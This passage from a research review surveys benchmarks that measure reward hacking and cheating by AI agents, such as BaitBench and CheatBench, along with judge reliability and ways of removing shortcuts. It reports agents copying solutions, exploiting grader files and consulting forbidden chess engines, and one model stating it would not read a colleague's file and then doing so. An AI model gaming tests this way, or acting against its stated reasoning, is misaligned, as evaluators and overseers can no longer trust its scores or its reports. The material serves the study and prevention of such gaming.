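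The low rates for the two newest models don't establish that they are more honest. Luo and colleagues did not equalize the groups' access to version history and the internet, so the newer models may have had fewer opportunities to copy. A model that stops copying may also fail the task, which removes that task from the calculation. This second effect was small for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had violations in 24 of the 36 tasks Fable 5.1 passed (67%), compared with 73% on the full set.

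On the other four benchmarks, no model had a violation rate above 13%. But in Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks, another 38% of Fable 5's passes were unearned but involved no proven violation. Counting only violations would have missed most of the unearned passes there.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Reviewers can miss a shortcut that they don't recognize. Some researchers avoid this problem by building a task around a shortcut they already know. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) does this with three tasks in which an agent writes a program to make predictions from a table of data. The agent tries to score well on a public test set, and the researchers then score the program on hidden data without the shortcut.

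In the first task, the rows come in groups, such as several measurements from one device. The number to predict is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the list of measurements, $\beta$ is a fixed set of weights and $b_e$ is an offset for group $e$. A program can learn the first term and apply it to any row. It can't calculate the offset from the measurements, but every group in the public test set also appears in the training data, so it can look up that group's earlier values.

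The first term and the offset each account for 40% of the variance in $y$, and noise for 20%. If the total variance is 1, a program that has learned the weights perfectly has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77. Averaging the group's four training values lowers the error to about 0.5. The hidden data contains only new groups, so this averaging doesn't help there.

In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so a program's expected accuracy on new data is no more than 50% unless it cheats.

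Across seven agents, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%, partly because more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments. The overall rate was 82.5% in the task with groups and 16.3% in the task with random labels. The 82.5% figure is open to dispute because someone who wants predictions for devices already in the data would want a program to use each device's history, and half of the runs included no instruction to avoid this. The runs with that instruction are better evidence of a willingness to cheat.

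*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work. Each task makes clear that the agent should do the work itself, contains a clue to a shortcut, and defines which act counts as cheating. In some tasks, the agent plays chess or Go from a favorable position in a tournament meant to test its skill. The game files reveal a service that can suggest moves. The agent is allowed to find the service, but asking it for a move counts as cheating. To check for cheating, a language model reads the whole run or a program classifies the recorded actions, depending on the task.

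The average cheating rate over ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In the board games alone, it ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of the tasks can't be completed honestly, so they test what an agent does after honest attempts fail. For example, when the agent has to count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, the checker rejects the true number. The cheating rates therefore don't measure how well the agents can do the tasks.

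Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, kept weaknesses common in existing test setups, such as storing information for the grader near the agent's own files, instead of adding shortcuts to the tasks. The tasks could also be solved honestly. Fixed rules flagged suspicious actions in the logs, and a separate check determined whether the answer was correct, so a run could be both correct and an exploit. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, the rate rose for all 13 models, including the two that started at 0%.

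### Whether instructions helped

In half of their runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule against relying on leaked or duplicated data. Phan and colleagues tried adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt.

| Agent | Test | Rate without the instruction | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven agents | BaitBench | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | BaitBench | 62% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | BaitBench | 51% | 59% |
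| GPT-6 Astra | CheatBench | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | CheatBench | 46% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | CheatBench | 37% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | CheatBench | 75% | 59% |

The instruction nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra but had little effect on average in BaitBench. The wording also mattered, since Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate rose to 80% when Phan and colleagues instead told it to solve the problem itself and submit its own work. The tests used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from the table why instructions worked better in CheatBench.

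In BaitBench, the rule often changed what agents wrote more than what they did. In matching pairs of runs where the agent used the shortcut both with and without the rule, it explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 10% of runs without the rule and 27% with it. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, this made almost no difference (56.3% with it, 55.6% without).

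Some apparent cheating comes from an unclear request. Phan and colleagues repeated an earlier chess test whose prompt asked for the ability to beat the best chess algorithms. GPT-6 Astra consulted a chess engine in 90% of games. When the prompt asked for chess ability "with other players", the rate fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 30% to 0%. An agent that can't beat a top engine by itself might reasonably conclude that help is allowed. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

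### How reliable the judges are

Two members of Luo and colleagues' team independently labeled 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them, or 87.2%. Two people can agree often by chance if most runs deserve the same label, so researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Luo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. The two people's agreement was only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. One was consistently harsher than the other.

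Using all three labels, the human reviewers agreed on 31 runs, and the automatic review gave the same label to each. This is limited evidence that the automatic review is accurate, because it excludes the eight runs that people found hard to classify. Even for the easier runs, 31 correct labels out of 31 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

Prasad and colleagues used two language models as judges, which gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. People also labeled 25 deliberately difficult cases, and each judge matched the human label in 19. The judges agreed with each other in 23 of the 25, but in five of those the human label was different. Results on such difficult cases understate the judges' usual accuracy, but they also show that two language models can make the same mistake.

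Thaman checked the fixed rules by hand and found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs. With a sample that small, up to about 7% of unflagged runs could still contain exploits. The rules flagged only 6.5% of runs overall, so the true exploit rate could be roughly double the flagged rate.

Written reasoning also has limits as evidence. In Thaman's tests, 28% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came without an explicit rationale. In one of Phan and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file with its next command, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have misjudged the run.

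### Robots and games without written reasoning

Thaman's rules apply to actions, so the same approach can work for a robot or a game agent. A simulator can record every position, force and contact, and a program can flag a HalfCheetah that spends most of an episode upside down or a StarCraft unit that leaves its agent's control. Outcome categories like those in Two-Bridge can separate wins by how they happened. These statistics cover every episode, but someone has to think of what to measure.

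Replays can reveal behavior that nobody thought to measure. Dharna and colleagues recount how Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*, with a reward for reaching screens that looked new. The agent left the first building and then stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden looked at that area and found animated water, flowers and moving characters, which kept producing slightly different screens, so the agent earned more reward by staying there. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

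However, people can watch only a small sample of replays. If a shortcut appears in 1% of episodes, someone who watches 50 has about a 60% chance of missing it ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.6$). As in the claw videos, incorrect behavior can also look right from the available viewpoint. Reviewers of a simulated robot can at least move the camera or check the contact forces.

Unusual behavior may also be good play. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that, according to David Silver, one of its developers, Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move turned out to be one of the best in the match, and a reviewer who marked down strange moves would have penalized it. A strange replay is therefore a reason to run another test, such as masking the opponent in robot wrestling or moving the coin in CoinRun. Like BaitBench's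 hidden data, the CoinRun test removes what the shortcut depends on and measures the agent again.

The idea of a violation is harder to apply to a robot, because a violation requires evidence of a deliberate choice and a robot leaves no statement of what it was trying to do. But a reviewer can still judge the robot's score unearned, which is enough to reject it as evidence of competence.

### Removing shortcuts or reviewing runs

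*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that benchmark makers should make shortcuts impossible, because this is much easier than checking every agent for them. It recommends that they hold back test material that agents' developers have never seen. The broader the claim being tested, the more this material should differ from what developers can practice on. New examples are enough for a claim about one fixed kind of problem, but a claim about web browsing in general needs entirely new tasks. Only five of the 17 benchmarks surveyed had a suitable held-out set, even counting sets that their makers had only promised.

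Thaman's results support removing loopholes from the test environment. Stricter checks, less access to files and other changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These changes also protect every later test, whereas a review must be repeated for each new set of runs.

But benchmark makers can't remove a shortcut they don't know about, and a repair can be incomplete. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used to reach protected material. Repeating the recorded commands no longer worked, but in fresh runs the agent found another copy of the material in one of seven attempts. After the team removed that copy, none of the new attempts reached the material.

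Fresh runs also show whether agents can succeed by doing the task as intended. In another of their tasks, agents had to reconstruct a digital description of an industrial robot arm, but three models retrieved an existing one instead. Each model then tried three more times with the internet blocked, and only one attempt, by Fable 5, passed. The earlier passes therefore gave little indication of how hard the task was.

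Kapoor and colleagues' argument about effort is also weaker than it was in 2024, because language models can now read thousands of logs. The models misjudge some runs, but they make it practical to review every passing run, at least for agents whose actions are easy to read.

Reviewing an agent's actions and testing it on held-out tasks are both necessary, because each can miss problems that the other catches. Kapoor and colleagues describe STeP, an agent that had the top score, 35.8%, on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's particular tasks, such as reaching a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the site's address. A log of this would show the agent visiting the right page, and only a test on a changed or unfamiliar site would reveal how narrow the skill was. But if each new programming task comes with its solution in the version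 history, an agent that copies solutions will pass held-out tasks too, and evaluators will find the copying only by reviewing its actions.
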